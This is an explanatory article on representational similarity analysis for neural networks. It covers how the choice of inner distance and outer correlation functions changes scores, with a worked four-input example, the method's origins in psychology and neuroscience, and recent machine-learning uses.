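# Representational similarity analysis of neural networks: the inner and outer similarity functions and what their choice changes

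## How representational similarity analysis works

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for comparing the internal activity of two neural systems that receive the same inputs. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, two layers of one network, or a network and a brain. RSA measures how far apart every pair of inputs lies within each system, then computes a single score for how well the two sets of distances agree. It does not need to match parts of one system with parts of the other. With the usual settings, a score of 1 means that the inputs have the same arrangement in both systems, and a score near 0 means that the two arrangements are unrelated.

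Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) named the method in *Representational similarity analysis*, a neuroscience paper. They wanted to test computer models against recordings of brain activity. Machine learning researchers now use the method on artificial networks alone, for instance to test whether two networks that differ only in their random starting weights develop similar internal representations.

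Anyone who runs the analysis has to choose how to measure the distance between two inputs and how to measure the agreement between two sets of distances. The same two networks can come out as identical under one pair of choices and as unrelated under another.

### The correspondence problem

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. For a given input, each unit produces a number, its activation, so a layer of 768 units turns a picture or a sentence into 768 numbers. The obvious way to compare two networks would be to feed both the same pictures and correlate the activations of unit 1 in one network with those of unit 1 in the other, then do the same for unit 2, and so on.

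The layers often do not even have the same number of units. In the tutorial *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Theiss (2024) ran the same 100 small photographs through four image-recognition networks and recorded the next-to-last layer of each. AlexNet and VGG11 gave 4,096 numbers per photograph, ResNet-50 gave 2,048 and ViT-B/16 gave 768, so the units of AlexNet cannot be matched one-to-one with those of ViT-B/16.

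Equal widths do not help much, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. Training does not push unit 12 in one network towards the same role as unit 12 in another. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) write in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that the two systems share no coordinate system, so "there is nothing to correlate".

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested whether independently trained networks contain the same units in a different order. They compared five copies of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model design, all with the same architecture and therefore the same widths. Using activations over 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), they matched each neuron in one model to the neuron in another model that correlated with it best. Because a search that large turns up some good matches by luck, they subtracted the best correlation found with a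 randomly rotated version of the other model's layer, and counted a neuron as matched if the excess was above 0.5. At the last checkpoint they studied, 5.7% of neurons passed. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6.

Switching off those few matched neurons disturbed the models' predictions far more than switching off the unmatched ones, so matching can identify important neurons. But even at the loosest threshold, a comparison that relied on matching would ignore almost nine in ten neurons, although the networks had the same design.

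This alignment problem arises only inside a network. At the output of an image classifier, a given column stands for the same class, such as "dog", in every network. Researchers call agreement between outputs functional similarity, as opposed to the representational similarity that RSA measures. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) surveys measures of both kinds. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure that ignores the order of the units is useful inside a network but makes no sense at the output, because it would treat two classifiers as equivalent when each is fully certain of a different class.

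One response to the correspondence problem is to fit a mapping that predicts the units of one system from the units of the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, note that such mappings can be hard to establish and generally require a separate set of experimental data. RSA needs no such mapping because it uses what they call the "representational dissimilarity trick". For each system, it builds a table of distances between inputs, with the same inputs as rows and columns for both systems. Given 100 photographs, a network with 4,096 units and a network with 768 units both produce a 100 by 100 table, and the entry for photographs 3 and 17 is in the same place in each.

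Theiss points out that RSA avoids the correspondence problem without solving it. A high score does not show which units in the two networks play the same role.

### Representations, conditions and the dissimilarity matrix

The *representation* of a layer is the matrix of activations it produces for a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. This matrix, written R, is N × D for N inputs and D units. In the AlexNet case, N is 100 and D is 4,096.

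Some networks produce a grid of values or several vectors for each input, so researchers must decide how to turn these into rows of a matrix. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same detectors at every position of a picture. Near its end, it holds a 7 × 7 grid of values for each of 2,048 detectors. Theiss recorded the layer that averages over each grid, which leaves 2,048 numbers per picture. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that cuts the picture into 196 patches and produces 197 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each patch and one for the classification token, which represents the whole picture. Theiss kept only the classification token's vector. For convolutional networks, Klabunde and colleagues describe two other options, which are to unroll the whole grid into one long row or to give each grid position its own row. The second option requires both networks to have grids of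 the same height and width, or some resizing, because otherwise the two matrices have different numbers of rows.

A *condition* is what one row represents. In machine learning, it is usually a single input. In neuroscience, where recordings are noisy, it is more often an average over repeated presentations of one stimulus, and some studies pool all the inputs in a category, such as every picture of a face or every recording of one vowel.

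Researchers choose the conditions before they choose a distance, and the choice of conditions can affect the result more than the effect under study. Khaous and Wisniewski tested this on the vowels of fifteen languages, using acoustic measurements as an independent reference for how the vowels should be arranged. They compared how well pre-trained speech and audio models and simple spectral features reproduced that arrangement, and found a gap of 0.0545 in RSA score between the two groups. Changing which vowel categories were compared, while keeping their number fixed, moved the gap by 0.146 on average. A better distance or correlation can't correct this, because both are computed only on the conditions already chosen.

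Kriegeskorte and Kievit think of a representation geometrically. Each unit is an axis of a space, and each row of R is a point in that space. A layer with two units gives points on a plane. A layer with 4,096 units gives points in a space that nobody can picture, but distances work the same way there. The *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM) is the table of distances between all pairs of points. The larger an entry, the more widely the layer separates the two conditions. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines the basic RDM, which is symmetric because the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i, and has zeros on its diagonal because each pattern is at distance zero from itself.

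A single entry means little on its own. For example, AlexNet's activations for the first two photographs in Theiss's set are 79.44 apart in straight-line distance. Whether that is large depends on the other distances in AlexNet, and it can't be compared directly with a distance in another network, whose activations may be on a different scale. The pattern of distances across the whole table can be compared between networks.

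Some authors tabulate similarities instead of distances and call the table a representational similarity matrix (RSM). Klabunde and colleagues treat the two kinds of table as equivalent. With the most common conversion, distance = 1 − similarity, the correlation between two tables is the same whether both contain distances or both contain similarities.

### Transformations that a measure can ignore

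A similarity measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying the transformation to a representation leaves the score unchanged. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, swaps two columns of the matrix R but doesn't change what the network computes. Few people would want a similarity score to change in this case.

The table follows Klabunde and colleagues' definitions of five common transformations. In it, "distance" means the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between points, and "angle" means the angle between two points as seen from the origin, where all activations are zero.

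| Transformation | In symbols | Effect on the points | Distances | Angles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permuting units | R → RP, P a permutation matrix | The axes trade places | Same | Same |
| Rotation (including reflection) | R → RQ, with QᵀQ = I | The whole cloud of points turns about the origin, or flips | Same | Same |
| Uniform scaling | R → aR, with a > 0 | The cloud grows or shrinks | All multiplied by a | Same |
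| Adding a constant vector | R → R + 1bᵀ | The cloud shifts without turning | Same | Generally change |
| Any invertible linear map | R → RA, A invertible | The cloud may stretch and shear | Generally change | Generally change |

In the fourth row, 1 is a column of N ones, so the transformation adds the same vector b for every input. A permutation is a special kind of rotation in this broad sense, and rotations and uniform scalings are special kinds of invertible linear map. Every row of the table is an affine transformation, which is an invertible linear map followed by a constant shift.

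A measure cannot detect differences it is invariant to, so more invariance is not always better. The right amount depends on which representations should count as equivalent. For most layers the numbering of units is arbitrary, so the measure should ignore permutations. Whether it should also ignore rotations is a matter of judgement. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes have a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". Rotating such a representation destroys the meaning of its axes, and the measure should detect that change.

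The dispute is sharpest over invertible linear maps. The survey recounts an argument by Maithra Raghu and colleagues that a measure should ignore them, since a linear layer directly after the transformed one could undo any such map, leaving the network's behaviour unchanged. Simon Kornblith and colleagues replied that this goes too far once a layer has more units than there are inputs. For example, 100 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions are normally linearly independent, and an invertible linear map can carry any 100 independent points onto any other 100 independent points. A measure that ignores these maps would therefore give any two such representations a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues also objected that linear maps affect training.

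RSA's invariances depend on the inner and outer similarity functions that the analyst chooses. A transformation leaves the score unchanged if it does not change the RDM, or if it changes the RDM only in ways that do not affect the comparison between RDMs. Uniform scaling is an example of the second case when the inner function is Euclidean distance and the outer function is a correlation. Tripling all activations triples every entry of the RDM, which does not change its correlation with another RDM.

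### The procedure

The analysis runs in four steps.

1. Choose N conditions, present them to both networks, and record the representations R (N × D) and R′ (N × D′). The widths D and D′ may differ.
2. Choose a function s_in that compares two rows of one representation. Apply it to all pairs of rows of R to fill an N × N matrix S, whose entry in row i and column j is s_in(R_i, R_j). Do the same within R′ to get S′.
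3. Flatten each matrix into a list, v(S) and v(S′). The list holds each distinct pair of conditions once, in the same order for both networks, and leaves out the diagonal. It has N(N − 1)/2 entries.
4. Choose a function s_out that compares two lists of numbers, and apply it.

In one line, the score is

m_RSA(R, R′) = s_out(v(S), v(S′)).

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues calls s_in the *inner similarity function* and s_out the *outer similarity function*, as does *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for representational similarity measures. Neuroscientists tend to speak instead of a dissimilarity measure and a way of comparing RDMs. The inner and outer names are convenient because they distinguish the step applied within each network, s_in, from the step that first compares the two networks, s_out.

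N conditions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because pairing each condition with the N − 1 others counts every pair twice. Four conditions give 6 pairs, 100 give 4,950 and 1,000 give 499,500. Khaous and Wisniewski point out that the number of pairs limits how finely the outer function can distinguish degrees of agreement. Six pairs are enough to illustrate the method but far too few to support a finding.

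Common inner functions include Euclidean distance, cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two patterns) and correlation distance (one minus the Pearson correlation between them, computed across units). For the outer function, Nili and colleagues accept in principle any measure of how closely two matrices agree, but they recommend a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on the idea that different AI models converge on a shared representation, explains that under a rank correlation, two representations are similar when they rank pairs of points in the same order. This interpretation no longer holds with a different outer function, and a score of 0.8 means different things under different combinations of functions.

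### A worked example with four inputs

Take a network A whose layer has just two units, and four inputs that produce these activations:

a = (1, 0), b = (4, 0), c = (0, 1), d = (3, 2).

Inputs a and b activate only the first unit, and b activates it four times as strongly as a does. Input c activates only the second unit, and d activates both.

Network B produces the same vectors scaled to length one. The lengths in A are 1, 4, 1 and √13 ≈ 3.61, so dividing each vector by its own length gives

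a = (1, 0), b = (1, 0), c = (0, 1), d = (0.83, 0.55).

In B, the inputs a and b have become the same point.

One choice of inner function is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For a and d in network A, this is 3/(1 × 3.61) = 0.83, so the cosine distance is 0.17. In network B, the dot product is 0.83 and both lengths are 1, so the distance is also 0.17. The distances match for every pair because dividing a vector by its length doesn't change its direction, and cosine distance depends only on the angle. The two RDMs are therefore identical, and any sensible outer function returns 1.

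With Euclidean distance as the inner similarity function, the distance between a and b is 4 − 1 = 3 in network A and 0 in network B. This table shows the distances for all six pairs. The last two columns give their ranks from smallest to largest, with tied distances sharing the average of their ranks.

| Pair | Cosine distance, A and B | Euclidean distance, A | Euclidean distance, B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
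| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b | 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 4 | 1 |
| a, c | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 5.5 |
| a, d | 0.17 | 2.83 | 0.58 | 3 | 2.5 |
| b, c | 1.00 | 4.12 | 1.41 | 6 | 5.5 |
| b, d | 0.17 | 2.24 | 0.58 | 2 | 2.5 |
| c, d | 0.45 | 3.16 | 0.94 | 5 | 4 |

Three outer functions give three scores for the two Euclidean columns.

Cosine similarity multiplies the columns entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the columns' lengths. The sum is 13.75, the lengths are 7.14 and 2.36, and the score is 0.82.

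The Pearson correlation does the same after subtracting each column's mean, which is 2.79 for A and 0.82 for B. The sum of products falls to −0.03. Dividing this by the lengths of the centred columns, 2.04 and 1.23, gives −0.01.

Spearman's correlation is the Pearson correlation of the two rank columns. The centred products add up to 1.5, and dividing by 16.99 gives a score of 0.09.

| Inner function | Outer: cosine | Outer: Pearson | Outer: Spearman |
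| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine distance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

So A and B are a perfect match, a fairly good match or no match at all, and all these figures are calculated correctly.

The two rows of scores differ because B keeps only the direction of each vector and discards its length. In A, inputs a and b point the same way and lie 3 apart only because b is longer. Inputs a and c point in quite different directions, but both are short, so they are the closest pair in A. In B, every vector has length one, so a and b coincide, while a and c tie for the widest separation. Removing length changes the Euclidean distances, which depend on both length and direction, but not the cosine distances, which depend only on direction.

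Network B rescales each of A's four vectors by its own factor, dividing b by 4, d by 3.61, and a and c by 1. If B had multiplied all four by the same number, every Euclidean distance would have been multiplied by that number and all the scores in the second row would be 1. Scaling each input by its own factor is not among the five transformations in the earlier table. No invertible linear map, with or without an added constant, could produce B from A, because two different points in A land in the same place in B. Klabunde and colleagues list this rescaling separately, as a way of preparing data before a comparison, and note that it preserves angles but changes Euclidean distances. An analyst who normalises the rows as a routine first step has therefore already made part of the choice of inner function, perhaps without noticing.

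The right row of scores depends on whether pattern length affects later computation. If later layers respond to how strong a pattern is, then A can distinguish a from b but B cannot, and a score of 1 hides a real difference between the networks. If the next operation in both networks rescales every pattern to a standard length, that difference has no effect and the low scores are misleading.

The cosine is 0.82, even though the Pearson correlation shows no agreement in the same numbers, because distances are never negative. Two lists of non-negative numbers always have a cosine of at least zero, and if most entries are well above zero, the cosine will be high whether or not the lists are related. If B's six distances are shuffled at random among the pairs, the cosine with A's list, averaged over all possible shuffles, is still 0.82 to two decimals. The Pearson correlation removes this effect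 by subtracting each list's mean.

The reason for dropping the diagonal is similar. Both RDMs have four zeros there by definition, so these entries agree perfectly but carry no information about either network. Including the diagonal when correlating the 4 × 4 Euclidean tables of A and B would give a Pearson correlation of 0.54, whereas the correct procedure gives −0.01.

The example omits correlation distance, a popular inner function, because it is useless with two units. Correlating two patterns across units starts with subtracting each pattern's mean from its activations, which turns (4, 0) into (2, −2), (3, 2) into (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5). Every two-unit pattern then has the form (t, −t), so any two point in either the same direction or opposite directions, and their correlation can only be +1 or −1. (A pattern with two equal activations, such as (2, 2), becomes (0, 0)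 and has no correlation with anything.) For both A and B, the correlation distance would be 0 between any two of a, b and d, and 2 between c and each of them. The RDM would record only which of the two units is more active. With hundreds or thousands of units, patterns can differ in many directions, so their correlations are no longer limited to +1 and −1.

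## From psychology and neuroscience to machine learning

Psychologists had the central idea of RSA almost forty years before the method had a name. Two researchers then turned it into a measure for artificial networks during a dispute in the philosophy of mind, and neuroscientists later named the method and established most of its usual settings.

### Second-order isomorphism

One of the oldest accounts of mental representation is that an internal image represents an object by resembling it. An image of a tomato, for example, would share something of the tomato's redness and roundness. The account fails if taken literally, since nobody expects to find a red, round pattern in the brain of someone looking at a tomato.

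In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon. Shepard called this *second-order isomorphism*, in which the similarities among objects match the similarities among their representations. A first-order isomorphism would instead match each object with its own representation. RSA applies the second-order idea to two representations by comparing the similarities within one to the similarities within the other.

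*Representation is representation of similarities* (Edelman, 1998) built a theory of vision on second-order isomorphism. In this theory, the visual system has a small number of modules, each of which responds most strongly to one reference shape. The modules' responses to a new shape show how similar it is to each reference shape, and this set of similarities represents the new shape.

The theory also distinguishes degrees of faithfulness. At the least, a representation should keep different objects distinct. A better one also preserves each object's nearest neighbour, and the best preserves the rank order of all the distances between objects. With enough objects, the rank order nearly determines their arrangement, apart from position, orientation and size. Two RDMs with a rank correlation of 1 meet the strictest condition, preserving the rank order.

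### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1989 that the activations of a neural network capture meaning, with nearby patterns standing for similar things. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a version of the correspondence problem in 1992, about matching meanings instead of units. They objected that Churchland's account gives no way to compare two individuals. It treats two concepts as similar if they have similar positions in the same space. But two people share a space only if its dimensions mean the same thing for both, and sameness of meaning is what the account was supposed to explain.

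Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that two spaces can be compared without matching their dimensions, by checking whether the points have the same relative distances in both. Their measure was what is now called RSA, with Euclidean distance as the inner function and a correlation, presumably Pearson's, as the outer function.

They justified the distances by their invariance to shifts, rotations and reflections, and the correlation by its invariance to scale. They had also considered comparing cluster trees, diagrams that show which inputs a network groups together, but they knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two trees are.

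To test the measure, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They had readings of each sample's light intensity at twelve wavelengths and presented the samples in four encodings, which they likened to the sensory systems of different species.

| Encoding | Input units | How it describes a sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 12 | Each intensity as a number between 0 and 1 |
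| Binary | 96 | Each intensity as eight binary digits |
| Gaussian | 60 | Each intensity as a bump of activity over five units |
| Sequential | 3 | The three digits of the sample's place in the list |

The sequential encoding carries some information about a sample's category, because the list of samples was sorted by colour. Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding. Each network had three hidden units (the units between input and output) and its own random starting weights.

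Correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were all above 0.87. Those between networks trained on different encodings were above 0.8 for the real, binary and Gaussian encodings, and somewhat lower when one of the networks was trained on the sequential encoding.

Some of this agreement was present before training. The distances among the real inputs correlated almost perfectly with those among the Gaussian inputs, so similar hidden layers are to be expected for that pair. The binary encoding is a better test, because its distances correlated at only about 0.6 with those of the other two. After training, the networks' hidden layers were more similar than their inputs. The shared task may explain much of this increase, since every network had to separate the same five categories.

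A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using the real encoding and a variant of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn. Among the others, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. Correlations with the inputs were much lower, at 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential variant, so the hidden layers were not simply copies of the inputs.

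The correlation between the two encodings, however, was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely cause. If they were right, agreement between "species" depends on the amount of training as well as the task, and the high figures from the first experiment do not hold in general.

The measure overcomes the objection that two spaces with different dimensions cannot be compared, provided that both individuals respond to the same inputs. Laakso and Cottrell took from Churchland the premise that distances between activations capture meaning. The measure can't test this premise, because the correlation between two sets of distances would be just as high if it were false.

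### Brains, behaviour and models

Neuroscientists also had a correspondence problem, because their measurements and models did not share a set of units. They recorded from single cells with electrodes and from whole brain regions with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. They also had behavioural data and computer models of vision. Edelman and colleagues applied similarity analysis to fMRI patterns in 1998, and several groups followed.

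Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini turned these scattered uses into a general framework in their 2008 paper. They aimed to relate three branches of neuroscience quantitatively: measurements of brain activity, measurements of behaviour, and computational models. Any of these can supply an RDM. For behaviour, the distances can come from similarity judgements, reaction times or how often people confuse two pictures. The researchers demonstrated the method by comparing fMRI patterns from two visual areas with a range of models, and tested the results with randomisation and bootstrap techniques.

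Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, traces RSA to Shepard and Chipman and cites a follow-up paper by Laakso and Cottrell from 2000. He contrasts RSA with pattern classification, a popular technique in which researchers train a program to tell from brain activity which category of picture a person is viewing. The researchers have to define the categories in advance, which can bias the result. RSA can treat every picture as its own condition and let any categories emerge from the distances between activity patterns.

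Kriegeskorte uses correlation distance to compute the RDM of a brain area or a model. An RDM can also come from a hypothesis without a working model. For example, to test whether a brain area sorts objects by category, a researcher can write down an RDM with small distances within categories and large distances between them, then correlate it with the area's RDM.

### The human-monkey comparison

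The best-known early application, *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008), compared monkeys and humans using their responses to the same 92 pictures of isolated objects. The responses came from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region late in visual processing that helps to recognise objects. Electrodes recorded 674 neurons in two monkeys. Four people were scanned, and the analysis used the 316 IT voxels that had responded most strongly to pictures in separate scans.

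The researchers filled one RDM for each species with correlation distances, citing earlier studies that had done the same, and compared the two RDMs with a Pearson correlation. The correlation was 0.49 over the 4,186 pairs of pictures. When they shuffled the picture labels 10,000 times, they almost never got a correlation that high (p < 0.0001).

The division between animate and inanimate objects could have produced this result by itself. Each group formed its own cluster in both species, so a pair with one object from each tended to have a high dissimilarity in both RDMs. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within categories. The correlation was 0.51 among animate objects, 0.20 among inanimate objects and 0.66 among pictures of humans. Among human faces it was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, but that set had only 12 pictures and so 66 pairs. The two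 species therefore share more than this division, although the agreement is weak for inanimate objects.

The method also works on one picture at a time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues took each picture's 91 distances to the others and correlated them between monkey and human. Agreement was lowest for an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that the human participants described as ambiguous.

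The use of Pearson's correlation shows that rank correlations, which later became the usual choice for comparing RDMs, were not a fixed part of the method in 2008.

### Deep networks and visual cortex

None of the vision models in the human-monkey study reproduced the clusters in IT cortex. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) repeated the test with 37 model representations, including the layers of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled pictures. Most of the other models were untrained or learned without labels.

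The representations ranged from 99 to 2,904,000 units. The researchers chose RSA because mapping that many units onto brain measurements would have required a great deal of extra data. They kept correlation distance as the inner function but used a rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a, as the outer one. Tau-a takes every pair of entries in an RDM, checks whether the other RDM puts them in the same order, and subtracts the share of disagreements from the share of agreements.

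The scores with human IT cortex were as follows.

| Representation | Kendall's tau-a |
| --- | --- |
| 27 models with little or no labelled training, combined | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 0.15 |
| AlexNet, layer 5 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 |
| AlexNet, layer 8 (output scores) | 0.13 |
| AlexNet layers and category detectors, reweighted | 0.38 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.26 to 0.48 |

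The noise ceiling is an estimate of how well a perfect model could score, given the noise in the brain data. Layer 7's score of 0.24 came close to the ceiling's lower bound, which makes it a much better result than the same score would be on data without noise.

To obtain the reweighted version, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte first trained three detectors on other pictures, including one that separates animate from inanimate objects. They then looked for the weighting of layers and detectors that best reproduced the human RDM. With their inner function, a simple regression can find these weights. Multiplying all the activations of a layer by w multiplies its squared Euclidean distances by w², and the squared distances of separate layers add up, so the RDM of a weighted combination is a weighted sum of the individual RDMs. Correlation distance fits this scheme because it is proportional to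 the squared Euclidean distance between patterns once each pattern has a mean of zero and a length of one.

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte fitted the weights on 88 of the 96 pictures, predicted the distances for the remaining 8, and repeated this until they had covered every pair. From the result, 0.38, they concluded that the reweighted model fully explained their IT data. This means only that they could not distinguish the model from a perfect one using those data, and quite different models could also score within the range from 0.26 to 0.48. AlexNet reached 0.38 only with the fitted weights and the category detectors.

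The study also shows that a score is hard to interpret without knowing its outer function. The reweighted model's RDM had a Kendall correlation of 0.38 with the human RDM, higher than the monkey RDM's. The agreement between the two species on the same pictures was reported in 2008 as 0.49, but that was a Pearson correlation, so comparing it directly with 0.38 would wrongly suggest that the monkey brain matched the human one better than the model did. The model has an advantage in this comparison because its activations contain no measurement noise, while the monkey recordings do.

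### What changed in machine learning

Researchers don't need a scanner to compare two artificial networks. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used almost seven and a half hours of fMRI data to obtain a human RDM for 92 pictures. Kriegeskorte explains that using more pictures in such experiments means showing each one fewer times, which makes its measured pattern noisier. A trained network with its random components switched off gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, so researchers need to present each input only once.

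With neural networks, the number of inputs depends mainly on computing power. Laakso and Cottrell used 627 colour samples in 1998, far more than the 92 pictures used in the brain study ten years later. With 10,000 inputs, an RDM has almost 50 million distinct entries.

Some of neuroscience's statistical methods became unnecessary in machine learning, where activations are exact. Noise in neural recordings makes measured distances too large on average, because even two recordings of the same pattern differ a little, and neuroscientists have developed distances that correct for this. Exact activations don't need this correction, and they don't need a noise ceiling either, because two networks with identical geometry will score 1.

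Machine learning papers often leave out significance tests as well, and this is harder to justify. The inputs are still a sample, and another sample might give a different score. Training from different random starting weights could also have produced a different network. Laakso and Cottrell accounted for this by training several networks for each condition.

Researchers also inherited the rank correlation, although part of the case for it came from brain measurement. The US National Institute of Mental Health course slides *MVPA 8* present it as the default for comparing RDMs. They explain that a distance of 4 is twice a distance of 2 only under certain conditions, including that the blood-oxygen signal responds linearly. That concern disappears when researchers read activations directly from a network. A rank correlation may still be the right choice for comparing two networks, but it needs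 a different argument, such as a reason to expect their distances to agree in order but not in proportion.

### Recent uses and their settings

Current papers still differ in their choice of functions. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* (2025) compares an image-recognition network with human brain scans and stays close to the neuroscience tradition. It uses correlation distance to build the RDMs for both network and brain, then compares the RDMs with Spearman's correlation. The description of the measure names the software toolbox used, NeuroRA, but gives no reason for either function. The same functions are used for sets of 50 photographs, 40 artificial shapes and 10 letters, although the photographs provide 1,225 pairs and the letters only 45.

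Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, used the method to study reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take. They trained two networks of nearly identical design to find the goal in a maze, and both succeeded. One learned with DQN, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring. The other learned with PPO, which adjusts the choice of actions directly.

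Two positions in the maze can be equivalent because they are interchangeable in the structure of the task or because they share the same best move. Positions are interchangeable, as in mirror-image corridors, when swapping them and relabelling the moves leaves the rewards unchanged. Halvagal and colleagues centred the activations and computed the cosine similarity for every pair of positions. In the DQN network, interchangeable positions had similar activations and positions with the same best move did not. The PPO network showed the reverse. A third network, which estimated rewards as DQN does but collected data as PPO does, resembled the DQN network. This suggests that the difference comes from what the networks learn to predict rather than how they collect data.

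The researchers averaged the similarity matrix entries for each kind of equivalent pair and compared these averages with the average over all pairs. This analysis has an inner function but no outer one, because they did not correlate the two networks' similarity matrices.

They could have used an outer function by writing each kind of equivalence as a table of ones and zeros, like Kriegeskorte's hypothetical category table, and correlating it with the network's matrix. However, a Pearson correlation with such a table depends on how common the ones are. Only 2.4% of the pairs were structurally interchangeable, while 30% shared a best move. If both kinds of pair stood out from the remaining pairs by the same amount, the correlation would be about three times as high for shared best moves. Averaging avoids this distortion, so leaving out the outer function was reasonable for this question.

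The same paper also tests a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The researchers described the maze to it in text, either as a tree drawn with keyboard characters or as a list of connections, and again used cosine similarity without an outer function. Positions with the same best move had similar activations under both descriptions. Structurally interchangeable positions had more similar activations than positions at the same depth in the tree, but only when the prompt contained the drawing. The geometry of the model's activations therefore depended on the prompt's wording as well as on the task.

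Halvagal and colleagues justify cosine similarity as the typical choice of inner function, and list their reliance on it among the study's limitations. This could affect their main comparison because cosine similarity ignores the length of a pattern, as the example with four inputs showed. If a network encoded expected reward partly in how strongly its units respond, two positions with very different expected rewards could still have a cosine similarity of 1.

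## The inner function and what it treats as the same

The inner function compares two rows of one representation. If it ignores some difference between two inputs, the RDM doesn't contain that difference, and no outer function can recover it.

Correlation distance is still the usual choice of inner function. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models and treated correlation distance followed by Spearman's correlation as standard RSA. Correlation distance is invariant to fewer transformations than it appears to be, and even a careful survey misstates which ones.

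### The common choices

Let x and y be a layer's activation patterns for two inputs, each a row of D numbers, where x_k is the activation of unit k in x. The dot product x·y is the sum of x_k y_k over all units, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and x̄ is the mean of x_k over all units.

| Inner function | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Euclidean distance | ‖x − y‖, the square root of the sum of (x_k − y_k)² |
| Squared Euclidean distance | ‖x − y‖² |
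| Mahalanobis distance | √[(x − y) C⁻¹ (x − y)ᵀ] |
| Linear kernel | x·y |
| Cosine distance | 1 − x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) |
| Correlation distance | 1 − (x − x̄)·(y − ȳ) / (‖x − x̄‖ ‖y − ȳ‖) |
| Gaussian kernel | exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) |

The two kernels are similarities, so a large value means the inputs are alike. The Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical patterns and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ, which the analyst chooses. Two patterns at distance σ have a similarity of 0.61 and two at distance 3σ have a similarity of 0.01, so the kernel separates near neighbours well and treats all distant pairs as about equally unlike.

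In the Mahalanobis distance, C is a covariance matrix, a table of how much each unit varies and how much each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences along directions with a lot of variation and stretches those along directions with little. Analysts can estimate C from the noise in repeated measurements or from the patterns themselves, and the two resulting distances behave quite differently.

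Most of these functions are close relatives, because

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y.

If every pattern has length one, the right-hand side is 2 − 2 x·y, which is twice the cosine distance. Euclidean and cosine distance can therefore order pairs of patterns differently only when the patterns differ in length, as in the example with four inputs. Correlation distance is cosine distance computed after subtracting each pattern's own mean.

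### Which changes leave the matrix the same

Renumbering the units changes none of these functions, since each of them treats all units alike.

A rotation Q replaces x with xQ and y with yQ. The dot product becomes xQQᵀyᵀ, which equals x·y because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Lengths stay the same too, since a squared length is the dot product of a pattern with itself. Euclidean distance, cosine distance and both kernels depend only on dot products and lengths, so a rotation does not change their matrices. Correlation distance also uses the mean across units, which a rotation can change.

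Multiplying all activations by a positive number a leaves cosine and correlation distances unchanged. It multiplies every Euclidean distance by a, and every squared distance and dot product by a². With σ fixed, it raises each entry of the Gaussian matrix to the power a², which changes the ratios between entries but not their order. Whether that affects the score depends on the outer function.

Adding the same vector b to every pattern leaves their differences unchanged, because (x + b) − (y + b) = x − y. Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian kernel use only these differences, so they stay the same too. Dot products and cosine distance do change. For example, the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995.

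An invertible linear map A changes everything in the table except one version of the Mahalanobis distance. If the analyst computes C from the same patterns, the map turns C into AᵀCA, and the two changes cancel:

(x − y)A (AᵀCA)⁻¹ Aᵀ(x − y)ᵀ = (x − y) C⁻¹ (x − y)ᵀ.

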